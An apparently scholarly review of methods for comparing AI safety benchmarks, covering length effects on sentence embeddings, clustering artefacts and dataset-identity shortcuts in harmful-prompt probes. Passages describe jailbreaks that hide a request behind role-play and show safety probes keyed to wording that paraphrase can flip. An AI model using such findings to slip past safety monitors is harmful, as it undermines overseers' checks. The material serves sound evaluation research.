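Bennion and colleagues describe the separation between their clusters as clear and take it as a sign of strong thematic boundaries. By the rule of thumb given earlier, though, their silhouette score of 0.470 is weak, just short of reasonable. The score should also be compared with what k-means produces on data with no groups, rather than with zero. When k-means divides points scattered evenly over a square into six clusters, the average silhouette is still above 0.3, because most points are closer to the points in their own cluster than to those in the next.

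The silhouette score also measures how well the clusters separate on UMAP's flat map, not in the original embeddings. If most of a prompt's 30 nearest neighbours come from its own benchmark because they share a style, UMAP links the prompt to them and draws the group together, pushing unlinked prompts away. K-means then finds a compact group, which gets a high score even if its prompts involve different kinds of harm.

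The UMAP documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls k-means "a poor choice" for clustering UMAP's output, because k-means works best on round clusters and UMAP doesn't necessarily produce them. Another page, *Using UMAP for Clustering*, adds that UMAP can split one real cluster into several. That page still treats UMAP as a useful first step for other clustering methods, so the objection is to relying on it without checking the results.

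Research on such maps supports this. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) compares UMAP maps made from the same data with the same settings. In one map, a second class of points splits a class in two, while in another the class stays whole. The split version has a lower silhouette score, but the score can't show whether the split is real or an artefact of the map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves mathematically that a map made with t-SNE, the other program Bennion and colleagues tried, does not reliably show how strongly the original data cluster. The paper uses the average silhouette score as one measure of that strength. The proof doesn't cover UMAP.

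Choosing a pipeline by its silhouette score is therefore risky. The 16 candidates produced different maps, and the program that most exaggerates the gaps between groups may get a high score.

Computing the score on the original embeddings would remove the distortion caused by the map, but it wouldn't show why the groups are separate. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, tested this with texts whose topics were already known. They pooled newspaper articles, summaries of bills in the US Congress and presidential executive orders, all labelled with the same 21 policy topics. They embedded the texts with ten models, including MiniLM and MPNet, and ran k-means on the original embeddings.

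The clusters partly followed the source of the texts. To measure this, Fan and colleagues removed information about the source from the embeddings, clustered them again, and compared *purity*, the share of texts that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. For all three sources together, purity rose from 0.269 to 0.411 with MiniLM and from 0.334 to 0.481 with MPNet. Removing source information should have made little difference if source had played no part in the original clusters.

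Newspaper articles and executive orders differ in more ways than two sets of harmful prompts do, so the effect may be smaller in safety benchmarks. But the mechanism is the same, and it doesn't seem to be limited to political texts. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) examined six document collections and ten embedding models. On average, suppressing unwanted structure in the embeddings helped them capture meaning, even when the correction used no source labels.

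The map by Bennion and colleagues does provide evidence that the benchmarks aren't interchangeable. If prompts from different benchmarks gather in different regions, their texts differ systematically. Harm coverage may well be part of that difference, but the map can't separate it from the effects of source, length and style.

### The sample size and the remaining limits

The paper's sample-size calculation has two errors, although neither undermines the results. To find how many prompts each cluster needs, Bennion and colleagues use the formula

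n = 2(z_α + z_β)² / d².

Here d is the size of the difference that the study should be able to detect, in standard deviations. The two z values depend on how often the researchers are willing to report a difference that isn't there (α) and how often they want to detect a real one (the power). The paper sets d at 0.5, α at 0.15 and the power at 80%. For a two-sided test, the z values are 1.44 and 0.84, so

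n = 2 × (1.44 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 41.6,

which rounds up to 42 prompts per cluster. The paper gives 109. A one-sided test would need only 29, so that doesn't account for the figure either. With the same α and power, 109 would be right for a difference of about 0.31 standard deviations.

The second error is in the total. The paper's formula multiplies the prompts per cluster by 15 clusters, by 1.2 and by five benchmarks, which gives 9,810 if n is 109. The printed total is 8,175, which omits the factor of 1.2. That total may be more sensible than the formula because, according to the text, the 15 clusters already include an extra 20% on top of the 12 categories in Aegis 2.0. If n is 42 and the 20% is added only once, the total is 3,150. The conference proceedings version of the paper by Bennion and colleagues has the same figures and formula, so the errors aren't confined to an early draft.

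Both corrections leave the study with more prompts than its own formula requires, so it probably wasn't too small by that standard. The choice of α is more of a concern. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that they accepted an 85% confidence level instead of the usual 95%. This triples the risk of a false positive in each comparison, from 5% to 15%, though they call the added risk marginal. Five benchmarks form ten pairs, so comparing every pair in each of the six clusters would take 60 tests. About nine of those would come out positive even if the benchmarks were identical.

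Bennion and colleagues also acknowledge several limits. Reducing embeddings to two dimensions loses information, the choice of embedding model restricts what the analysis can detect, and the results may not apply beyond these five benchmarks. They add that the benchmarks reflect Western ideas of harm, that weighting all five equally ignores how widely people use each one, and that a finding about a cluster may not hold for the individual prompts in it. This last limit is especially relevant to the self-harm result, where the whole cluster's name is based on four prompts. A larger sample would reduce the random error in the map, but the longest prompts would still come from the same two benchmarks.

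## Can length alone change a map of what prompts are about?

Prompt length can distort a map only if it affects the embeddings. An *encoder*, the model that computes embeddings, doesn't take length as a separate input, but length can still affect the embeddings through the way the encoder combines the words of a text and through the limit on how many words it accepts.

### How an encoder turns many words into one embedding

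An encoder first splits a text into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. It computes a list of numbers for each token and adjusts each list to the surrounding text, so "bank" gets different numbers next to "river" and next to "loan". Most encoders then average these lists, a step called *mean pooling*. For a text of n tokens with lists x₁ to xₙ, the embedding is

μ = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n.

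Programs usually rescale the result to length 1, so that only its direction counts.

Dividing by n often doesn't cancel out length, because the embeddings of unrelated texts can share a common direction. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.924 between random pairs of Reddit comments with DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to compare sentences. With two encoders trained for that purpose, the averages were 0.520 (BGE) and 0.111 (MPNet).

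A simplified model shows why longer texts would drift towards the common direction. Suppose each token's list is the sum of a part c that all texts share and a random part with an average squared length of v. Averaging over n tokens leaves c as it was but shrinks the squared length of the random part to about v/n. The cosine similarity of two unrelated texts is then roughly

|c|² / (|c|² + v/n).

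With |c|² = 1 and v = 10, this is 0.5 for texts of 10 tokens and 0.91 for texts of 100. Real texts have topics, so their tokens don't vary at random and the similarity levels off sooner. If c is zero, unrelated texts don't grow more alike with length, so length should have only a weak effect in an encoder with a weak common direction.

Averaging isn't the only cause. Repeating a text would leave its average unchanged if the token lists stayed the same, but Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* that repetition can change an embedding a good deal. They trained a MiniLM model on pairs of short questions, averaging about 14 tokens. After this training, "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a cosine similarity of 0.06, which rose to 0.42 when each question was repeated 100 times. In MiniLM without this training, repetition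 lowered the similarity on a larger set of sentence pairs. Xiao and colleagues conclude that training spreads embeddings out evenly only over the range of lengths in the training data.

*Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024) describes the same crowding of longer texts into a narrow space and attributes models' poorer performance on those texts to this crowding.

Mean pooling also discards information about how varied the tokens were, so two quite different texts can have similar averages. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, with a score from 0 (none) to 1. Training an encoder to compare texts usually reduced the loss. It reduced the loss slightly for the usual version of MPNet, from 0.117 to 0.100, but increased it for one version of MiniLM, all-MiniLM-L12-v2, from 0.242 to 0.313.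 The study didn't vary length, but its result is a reason not to assume that MiniLM behaves like MPNet.

### What the encoder never processes

Encoders have a maximum input length, and the software drops any text beyond it. The model card for Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2* lists a limit of 384 tokens. For all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the limit is 256, according to a user who quotes its model card (luciancap001, in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*). A maintainer replied that the training texts were shorter than 256 tokens, and that longer inputs gave worse results than the same inputs cut to 256. Loading the model through a more general software library sets the limit to 512 instead, so two analysts can get different embeddings from the same model and prompts.

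English text has roughly four to five characters per token, counting spaces, so a 2,500-character prompt comes to between 500 and 625 tokens. Two places in the input go to markers for the start and end of the text. That gives:

| Encoder | Token limit | Characters kept | Characters cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 256 | about 1,000–1,300 | about 1,200–1,500 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 384 | about 1,500–1,900 | about 600–1,000 |

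MiniLM therefore discards half or more of such a prompt, and MPNet discards between a quarter and two-fifths. Code and misspelt words take more tokens, so the models discard a larger share of prompts that contain them.

Truncation could have affected only a minority of the prompts in the five-benchmark map. Bennion and colleagues don't say which versions of MiniLM and MPNet they used, but a 700-character prompt has at most about 175 tokens and fits within either limit. Only prompts in the long tail, which extends past 2,500 characters, are at risk. The length of the training inputs could affect more prompts. Sentence Transformers trained its MPNet encoder on inputs of no more than 128 tokens, or about 500 to 640 characters, so a typical prompt from Gretel's dataset or WildGuardMix is longer than any input used in that training.

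Truncation always removes the end of a prompt, which may be the most important part. A jailbreak can have 1,500 characters of role-play setup before the request for stalking advice. MiniLM's embedding of that prompt would reflect only the role-play.

Even within the limit, the opening of a text affects its embedding more than the rest does. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (*Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, 2024) inserted placeholder text at the beginning, middle or end of documents and compared the embeddings before and after. Insertions at the beginning lowered the similarity by up to 12.3% more than insertions at the end. When they instead deleted half of the sentences, the median similarity was 10.6% lower if the deleted half came from the beginning.

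People tend to put important things first, which could have explained the deletion result. Lee and colleagues therefore shuffled the sentences and used regression to estimate how much each one contributed to the document's embedding. Whichever sentence came first still tended to get a higher weight. The correlation between position and weight was weak, between −0.08 and −0.13 depending on the type of encoder. They did not name MiniLM or MPNet among their models. If those two models share the tendency, a cover story at the start of a jailbreak will influence the embedding more than its share of the words would suggest.

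### The same comments at different lengths

The most thorough test of length comes from research on whether people online have begun to write more alike since ChatGPT appeared. Liu had reported that conservatives on one Reddit forum did so after December 2022, while liberals on another changed much less. Liu and Shu reanalyzed the same 6.06 million comments to check whether the finding was real.

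The measure was the average cosine similarity between all pairs of comments in a group. For n comments with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, each of length 1, and their sum s, it is

H = (|s|² − n) / (n(n − 1)).

This works because |s|² contains every pairwise product plus n products of a comment with itself, which the formula subtracts. For two comments whose cosine is 0.5, |s|² is 3 and H is (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. In a large group, H is almost exactly the squared length of the group's average embedding, so anything that all the comments share raises H, even if it is unrelated to meaning.

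Liu and Shu drew 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so the commenters and topics were the same at every length.

| Encoder | H at 10 words | H at 150 words |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.904 | 0.968 |
| BGE | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| MPNet | between 0.125 and 0.151 at all lengths, with no steady trend | |

The rise of 0.064 under DeBERTa is about eight times the shift of 0.0081 that Liu reported among conservatives. The rise under BGE was even larger, although BGE was trained to compare sentences, so using a sentence encoder is not enough to remove the problem.

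Comments that were naturally short or long followed the same pattern. Under DeBERTa, random pairs of comments had an average similarity of 0.879 when both had fewer than 15 words and 0.970 when both had more than 120. Longer comments were also closer to the average direction of the whole collection. The correlation between that closeness and the logarithm of length was 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE, which fits the simplified model above.

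### A placebo that keeps only length

The average length of conservatives' comments fell from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then held steady. A measure that rises with comment length will therefore fall until 2022 and then level off. A statistical test that projects the earlier fall into later years will show a jump, even if nobody's opinions or phrasing changed.

To find out how much of the result came from this, Liu and Shu built a *placebo*, a copy of the data from which they had removed everything except length. It works as follows:

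1. Sort all the sampled comments into narrow bands by word count.
2. Replace each comment with a random one from the same band, whatever its forum, author or date.
3. Recompute H for every group and month, and rerun the original test.
4. Repeat this fifty times and average the results.

In the real comments, conservatives' similarity rose by 0.0089 more than liberals', relative to each group's earlier trend. In the placebo data, the difference was 0.0072, or 81% as large. For conservatives, the monthly placebo series correlated with the real one at 0.97.

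Short comments might differ from long ones in subject, so the placebo could carry over some content along with length. To address this, Liu and Shu next cut a single pool of 8,000 long comments to match the lengths each group had actually written in each month, so every simulated group drew on the same authors and topics. This reproduced 78% of the difference under DeBERTa and 96% under BGE. Under MPNet, the difference was much smaller, but the experiment reproduced all of it (0.0032 simulated, 0.0031 in the real data), so length affected even the steadiest of the three encoders.

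Liu and Shu found the same artefact in 575,000 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, where answers on two large technical sites had grown longer after ChatGPT's release. With DeBERTa, similarity jumped on both sites, but it jumped slightly more in the placebo. BGE had been very sensitive to length on Reddit but barely responded to it here. An encoder's behaviour on one collection of texts is evidently a poor predictor of how it will behave on another.

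### One correction that works and one that can backfire

Liu and Shu prefer to correct for length by comparing comments of similar length. They divided the comments into five bands by word count, with cuts at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed H separately in each band, and averaged the five values with equal weight. The difference between the two political groups, measured in standard deviations of the monthly series, fell from 3.96 to 1.09 under DeBERTa and was no longer statistically significant. It was 0.44 under BGE and 0.08 under MPNet. The top band has no upper limit, so some variation in length remains within it.

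*Centring* is a more common remedy. The analyst subtracts the collection's average embedding from each text's embedding, which removes the common direction, and then usually rescales each result to unit norm. On the truncated Reddit comments, this replaced one length effect with another. After centring, DeBERTa's similarity was high at 10 words (0.337), close to zero at 40 and high again at 150 (0.321).

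The rescaling can even reverse a finding. As a check, Liu and Shu reanalysed 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, who had found that writers given an idea by an AI system produced more similar stories. The same effect appeared in the raw embeddings from all three encoders. After centring and rescaling, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike under all three.

This happened because AI-assisted stories lay closer to the average, so subtracting the average left only short remainders. If two stories lie almost on top of the average, one slightly to the left and the other slightly to the right, rescaling both remainders to the same length turns these nearly identical stories into opposites. When Liu and Shu used a distance measure that skips the rescaling, the original effect came back.

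A benchmark dataset written from templates, or by one language model, may well lie closer to the average than a varied one. Centring could then make the more repetitive dataset look more diverse.

The Reddit analysis warrants some caution because the authors chose their corrected measures after discovering the artefact. Their significance test was also too lenient, since it gave a positive result in 10–15% of simulations with no change in length, instead of the nominal 5%. This leniency further weakens the original finding but doesn't affect the truncation experiment, which doesn't use the test.

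### Length, or what comes with it?

Longer texts usually contain more ideas, so truncating a text usually reduces both its length and the number of ideas in it. The Reddit experiments therefore don't show whether similarity rises because there are more words or because there are more ideas to average together. In *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging more ideas is the main cause. They use *semantic shift* to mean the movement from one subject to another within a text.

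Part of the argument is a theorem about averages. Let C_pair be the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the k sentences of a text, and C_mean the average distance between those sentences and the embedding of the whole text. If that embedding is simply the rescaled average of the sentence embeddings, then

C_mean = 1 − √(1 − C_pair × (k − 1)/k).

When ten sentences cover much the same subject (C_pair = 0.2), C_mean is about 0.09, and the embedding represents each of them well. When the ten sentences are very different (C_pair = 0.8), C_mean is about 0.47, and the embedding doesn't closely resemble any of them. Real encoders process a whole text at once instead of averaging separate sentences, but the two quantities were still correlated in a large version of BGE (rank correlation 0.88).

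The other part is an experiment that separates length from content. Gao and colleagues lengthened sentences in three ways: by repeating each one, by adding the sentences that followed it, and by adding random sentences from the same collection. When the lengthened texts from scientific abstracts were ten sentences long, random additions drew the embeddings together about three times as much as repetition did. A search for a sentence's nearest match nearly always returned the same result after repetition, but did so only about 70% of the time or less after the other two treatments.

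So length alone had some effect, perhaps a third of the total in that test, and mixed content accounted for most of the rest. Xiao and colleagues got a more dramatic result, 0.42, from repetition alone, but they had trained their model only on very short texts and tested it on questions repeated 100 times, which no benchmark contains.

The dispute mainly affects which remedy someone comparing safety benchmarks should choose. The long prompt about the ex-wife's address has both more text and more subjects than the short one. If the number of words were the whole problem, comparing prompts of equal length would solve it. If Gao and colleagues are right, two 700-character prompts can still differ for reasons unrelated to harm, because one covers a single subject and the other also describes an office.

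#### A test that found little effect of length

The most direct and most reassuring evidence about MiniLM comes from *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (Foland, 2025). Foland had a language model write concise and wordy paraphrases of 490 paragraphs, most of them 40 to 100 words long. The all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embeddings of a paragraph and its paraphrase usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9, though the similarity fell when their lengths were very different. No component of the embedding had a correlation with relative length stronger than 0.45 in either direction, and Foland concluded that no single component was likely to shift the similarity much.

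That conclusion is sound for single components, but information about length could be spread across many of them. If 25 components were uncorrelated with one another and each had a correlation of 0.2 with length, together they would predict length perfectly. The correlations Foland found had a standard deviation of about 0.2, whereas chance would give less than 0.05 even if each of the 490 paragraphs counted only once. This suggests that the embeddings do carry some information about length. Foland also looked for it in the principal components, which combine correlated components into uncorrelated ones, and saw no strong pattern, so the signal may be too spread out to matter much for paragraphs of that size.

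### From Reddit comments to safety prompts

None of these studies tested MiniLM followed by UMAP and k-means, the combination used to make the five-benchmark map, and none used safety prompts. So length could have a large or negligible effect on that map.

Some evidence suggests the effect is modest. MPNet's results barely changed in the truncation test, and Foland's paraphrases stayed close together under MiniLM. Liu and Shu rated 31 published studies for their exposure to the artefact. Nine used sentence encoders to compare groups at a single point in time, much as a benchmark comparison does, and Liu and Shu judged none of these to be at risk.

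But the gap in length between benchmarks is far wider than in any of these studies. Conservatives' comments shrank by a little under half, while the typical prompt in WildGuardMix or Gretel's dataset is at least five times as long as one in the other three benchmarks. Foland's similarities fell at the extremes, and a fivefold difference is probably well within that range.

A clustering program also uses embeddings differently from Liu and Shu's average. A common direction that affects every prompt equally would raise H without creating clusters. But clusters could form if long prompts lay near that direction while short ones scattered around it, because the two groups would then occupy different regions. It is unknown how much UMAP would widen or close that gap.

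An analyst can test whether length alone changed the map by running the length checks on the benchmark's own prompts, with the encoder that produced the map. The placebo uses existing embeddings, so it takes almost no extra compute. The truncation test is harder to apply to safety benchmarks. The first ten words of a long Reddit comment are usually still on topic, but the first ten words of a jailbreak may only introduce a novelist with writer's block, in which case truncation removes the harmful request as well as shortening the prompt.

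## Can a classifier tell which benchmark a prompt came from?

Length is only one feature of a prompt that may reflect who made it. An analyst can test for all such features at once by training a classifier on prompts from several benchmarks and measuring how often it correctly identifies the source of new ones. The features that reveal a prompt's source are its *dataset identity*. High accuracy means that the benchmarks differ, though not necessarily in the harms they cover.

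### The test in images and ordinary text

This test comes from computer vision, where Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced it as "Name That Dataset" in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve well-known collections. It identified the source of new images correctly 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Torralba and Efros accepted that much of this was because the collections had different purposes, with more city streets in some and more countryside in others. They therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, and the classifier was still correct 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

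The classifier can also succeed for reasons unrelated to what the images show. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) reported 84.7% accuracy on three much larger image collections, where guessing gives 33%. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) traced much of this success to the original size of the images. Software had resized them all to the same dimensions, but resizing leaves faint traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested this by giving three trained classifiers 1,000 computer-made textures that depicted nothing. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of one collection, the classifiers assigned 75–83% of them to that collection.

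Superficial features of a text can reveal its label as well as its source. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined two datasets in which crowdworkers had read a sentence and written three more: one that had to be true given the first, one that might be true and one that was false. The right label depends on both sentences, but a classifier given only the new sentence was right 67% of the time on one dataset and about 53% on the other. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time. The workers' writing habits provided clues to the label. They often used words such as "nobody" in false sentences, and their "might be true" sentences tended to be long.

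Gururangan and colleagues also explain why deleting the easy examples may not help. If someone removes every false sentence containing "no", the word will appear mostly in the other two classes and become a new clue. They suggest balancing such features across the classes instead.

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, applied the source-naming test to collections of web pages. Their classifier distinguished two collections with similar filters 87.4% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine-learning researchers. The classifier's accuracy fell to 72.4% without the formatting and to 66.0% after a language model rewrote the texts as plain prose. Word counts alone gave 63.5%. Formatting, vocabulary and subject matter all seem to have contributed, so the classifier could still use the others when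 one was removed.

### Naming the source of a safety prompt

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran the test on safety data, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The malicious prompts, just under half of the total, include the plain harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, such as an email. The harmless prompts come from sources such as the Enron email archive and collections of ordinary instructions.

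Fomin ran each prompt through a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on these activations, identified the source dataset 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, first processed activations from a slightly earlier layer.

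A person could recognise several of these datasets at a glance, which makes the 96.6% less alarming. One consists of emails with a subject line and a body, another contains software tool output, and the password prompts all include the same instructions about a secret password. It should be harder to tell one set of short harmful questions from another.

*Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) used more similar material, seven datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. With the chatbots' replies hidden and obvious markers removed, a probe identified the source 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection from which Aegis 2.0 took some of its prompts, stood out most clearly.

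### Leaving one dataset out

Dataset identity causes trouble when a classifier uses it to answer a different question. Fomin's main probes classified prompts as malicious or benign. Researchers usually test such probes by *cross-validation*. They pool the datasets, split the pool into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Every dataset then supplies both training and test prompts, so a probe can score higher by recognising which dataset a prompt came from.

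*Leave-one-dataset-out* testing (LODO) prevents this by keeping a whole dataset out of the training. For dataset Dᵢ, the score is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ),

where f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, and M is any measure of performance, such as accuracy. The tester repeats this for each dataset in turn. Fomin did so 17 times, after merging two similar password datasets.

Fomin's main measure is the *AUC*, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 with LODO. In a thousand such pairs, the probe would put about 4 in the wrong order by the first estimate and 88 by the second. Three other models showed the same pattern:

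| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The last gap should be 16.9 if the two AUCs beside it are right.)

Some of the fall may come from how Fomin combined the results. The LODO figure pools the scores of 17 separately trained probes, and a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing on each dataset. The best cut-off between malicious and benign ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Pooling such scores can lower the AUC even when each probe ranks the prompts within its own test dataset well. But pooling can't explain all of the fall, because accuracy on individual datasets fell too.

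For 11 of the 17 datasets, a probe can get the right label just by identifying the dataset, because six are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign. A probe that learned to treat anything resembling an Enron email as benign would classify the Enron part of a cross-validation test correctly even if it couldn't recognise attacks. It can't learn that rule when Enron is left out of the training data.

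Single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap, because it persists in datasets that mix malicious and benign prompts. It averaged 12.5 points over five of these. (Fomin excluded a sixth, which is 95% malicious and would have raised the average to 41.1.) The clearest example is jayavibhav, a dataset that is half malicious and half benign. The probe's accuracy on it was 94.5% when it had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 69.1% when it had not. Knowing that a prompt comes from jayavibhav doesn't help the probe guess its label, so that shortcut can't account for the 25-point gap.

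That gap has several possible explanations. The malicious and benign halves of jayavibhav might differ in style in a way that a probe could learn only from that dataset. The dataset might instead contain attacks that are rare elsewhere, or its makers might have defined "malicious" differently. LODO can't separate these explanations, because leaving out a dataset removes its style, subject matter and labelling rules together.

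Fomin has some evidence that the particular dataset matters beyond the type of attack. With LODO, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench's prompts but only 42.8% of HarmBench's, although both consist of harmful requests. Leaving out whole categories of prompts instead of single datasets lowered overall accuracy by only another 2.6 points. But accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench together dropped from 71.1% to 44.6% when neither was available for training, so examples of the same kind of request did help.

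### Taking the source information out

If the probes were relying on dataset identity, removing that information should make them perform better on datasets they weren't trained on. Fomin tested this by deleting individual features and removing whole directions from the activations.

To find the features, Fomin compared the weight wⱼ that the full probe gave to feature j with its weight when dataset i was left out, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾. The smallest ratio over all the datasets is the feature's *retention*:

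rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ.

A retention near 1 means the feature mattered about as much whichever dataset was missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, and 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts by this definition. Other reasonable cut-offs would have given counts from 7 to 28.

Deleting all 14 shortcuts lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried much the same information. Fomin rightly concludes, "we therefore do not claim shortcuts cause the gap."

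The other method, *subspace projection*, treats a prompt's activations as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Fomin found the 16 directions that were most useful for identifying a prompt's dataset and removed the differences between points along them. For a single direction u of length 1, this means replacing each point x with x − (u·x)u, which gives all points the same position along u.

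This made the probes slightly worse. Average performance on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Performance on single datasets changed far more, rising by 21.4 points on a set of email attacks and falling by 34.4 on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The directions that identify datasets evidently also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious, so the method removed some of both. Fomin tried five other standard remedies, plus a version of the feature deletion on Gemma-3-27B, and none improved performance by more than 0.7 points.

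Fan and colleagues had more success removing source information from political texts, perhaps because their three sources shared one list of topics, so a text's source only weakly predicted its topic. In Fomin's collection, the source often completely determines the label.

If two safety benchmarks cover the same harms in different styles, removing the source information should make a comparison fairer. But if one is mostly about fraud and the other mostly about self-harm, removing that information will also erase part of the difference the analyst set out to measure.

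### Instruction patterns and trigger words

Fomin's experiments show that something specific to each dataset helps the probes, but they don't identify what it is. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for it in *False Sense of Security* by changing the prompts.

They first tested probes trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets, but much lower on harmful datasets not used in training. Across seven language models, it dropped by 56 to 99 percentage points on AdvBench and HarmBench, but by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, a harmless dataset.

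Many of these scores are far worse than chance. One Llama probe recognised only 7.5% of HarmBench's prompts as harmful. A likely reason is that its harmful training examples, from ForbiddenQuestions, were questions, while the harmless ones, from Alpaca, were instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench also contain mostly instructions ("Provide instructions on how to steal from a store..."), so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would misclassify most of their prompts.

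Wang and colleagues next trained naive Bayes, a much simpler classifier that only counts single words and short sequences of words. Its accuracy on new prompts from the training datasets ranged from 84% to 100%, and was above 95% in most cases. So these scores don't prove that the probes learned anything deeper than wording. But the two methods could reach similar scores in different ways, and word counts can legitimately reflect what a prompt is about, since people who ask about bombs usually write "bomb".

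A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. GPT-4o rewrote prompts from four harmful datasets to make them harmless while keeping their structure, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to change how the instructions were phrased, and the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Since the prompts were harmless both before and after paraphrasing, the probes must have been reacting largely to how they were written.

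Individual words also triggered the probes. The probes flagged 40–80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a test built from harmless requests that contain alarming words. This fits what Golchin and Wetter found about the cue words in AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues asked three language models directly whether prompts were safe, and the answers were right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The weakness therefore lay in the probes and their training data. A probe trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset can score almost perfectly by learning any difference between the two, and nothing in the training favours harmfulness over other differences.

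Better training data seems to reduce the problem. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) trained classifiers on the more varied prompts in WildGuardMix and found that they transferred relatively well to other safety datasets. The classifiers still flagged too many harmless prompts, which the paper attributes mainly to the datasets' different definitions of harm. Differences in annotation can therefore look like a failure to generalise.

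Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested how well words alone predict the labels in public safety datasets. They examined 26 datasets, including BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, and could run the test on 14. A classifier that used words but ignored their order had an AUC between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14.

They responded by building new datasets from *minimal pairs*, in which a harmful and a harmless prompt share as many words as possible. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks which home printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes, and the harmless one replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money". While a language model wrote the pairs, a program tracked which words appeared more often in one kind of prompt than the other, so that later pairs could correct the imbalance. Some clues still remained. By the end, pairs with "never" only in the harmful prompt outnumbered pairs with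 it only in the harmless prompt by 13,896. A further round of editing cut that excess to 7,377, out of more than half a million pairs.

### What a high score means for harm coverage

These experiments mostly concern detecting harmful prompts, whereas a coverage study identifies which kinds of harm each benchmark contains. In a coverage study, a high score on the source-naming test is a warning sign but not proof of an artefact, because benchmarks about different harms should be distinguishable by their content. Mansour and Heckel's classifier named the source 98.25% of the time when the choices included code, scientific papers and Wikipedia, which does not indicate a fault in the data.

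An analyst can work out how much of the score a difference in harm coverage could explain. Suppose two benchmarks are the same size, and p(h) and q(h) are the shares of their prompts that fall in harm category h. Someone who knew only a prompt's category could name its benchmark correctly, at best, this often:

½ × Σ max(p(h), q(h)), added up over all the categories.

If one benchmark is 60% privacy and 40% fraud, and the other is the reverse, a classifier using only the category could be right at most ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 60%, of the time. A classifier that scored 95% would have to be using something else. That could be length or style, but it could also be finer differences in content. For example, one benchmark's privacy prompts might be about stalking and the other's about medical records.

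A high classifier score also doesn't show that differences between sources distorted the clusters. A classifier can use any difference that separates the sources, even a faint one, while k-means uses only overall distances. Saleknia and Sabokrou tested both on the same image features. A simple classifier named the source 66.9% of the time, but the clusters matched the sources only 47% of the time, where chance is 33%. Information about the source therefore had much less influence on the clusters. Text may behave differently, since source did affect the clusters of political texts.

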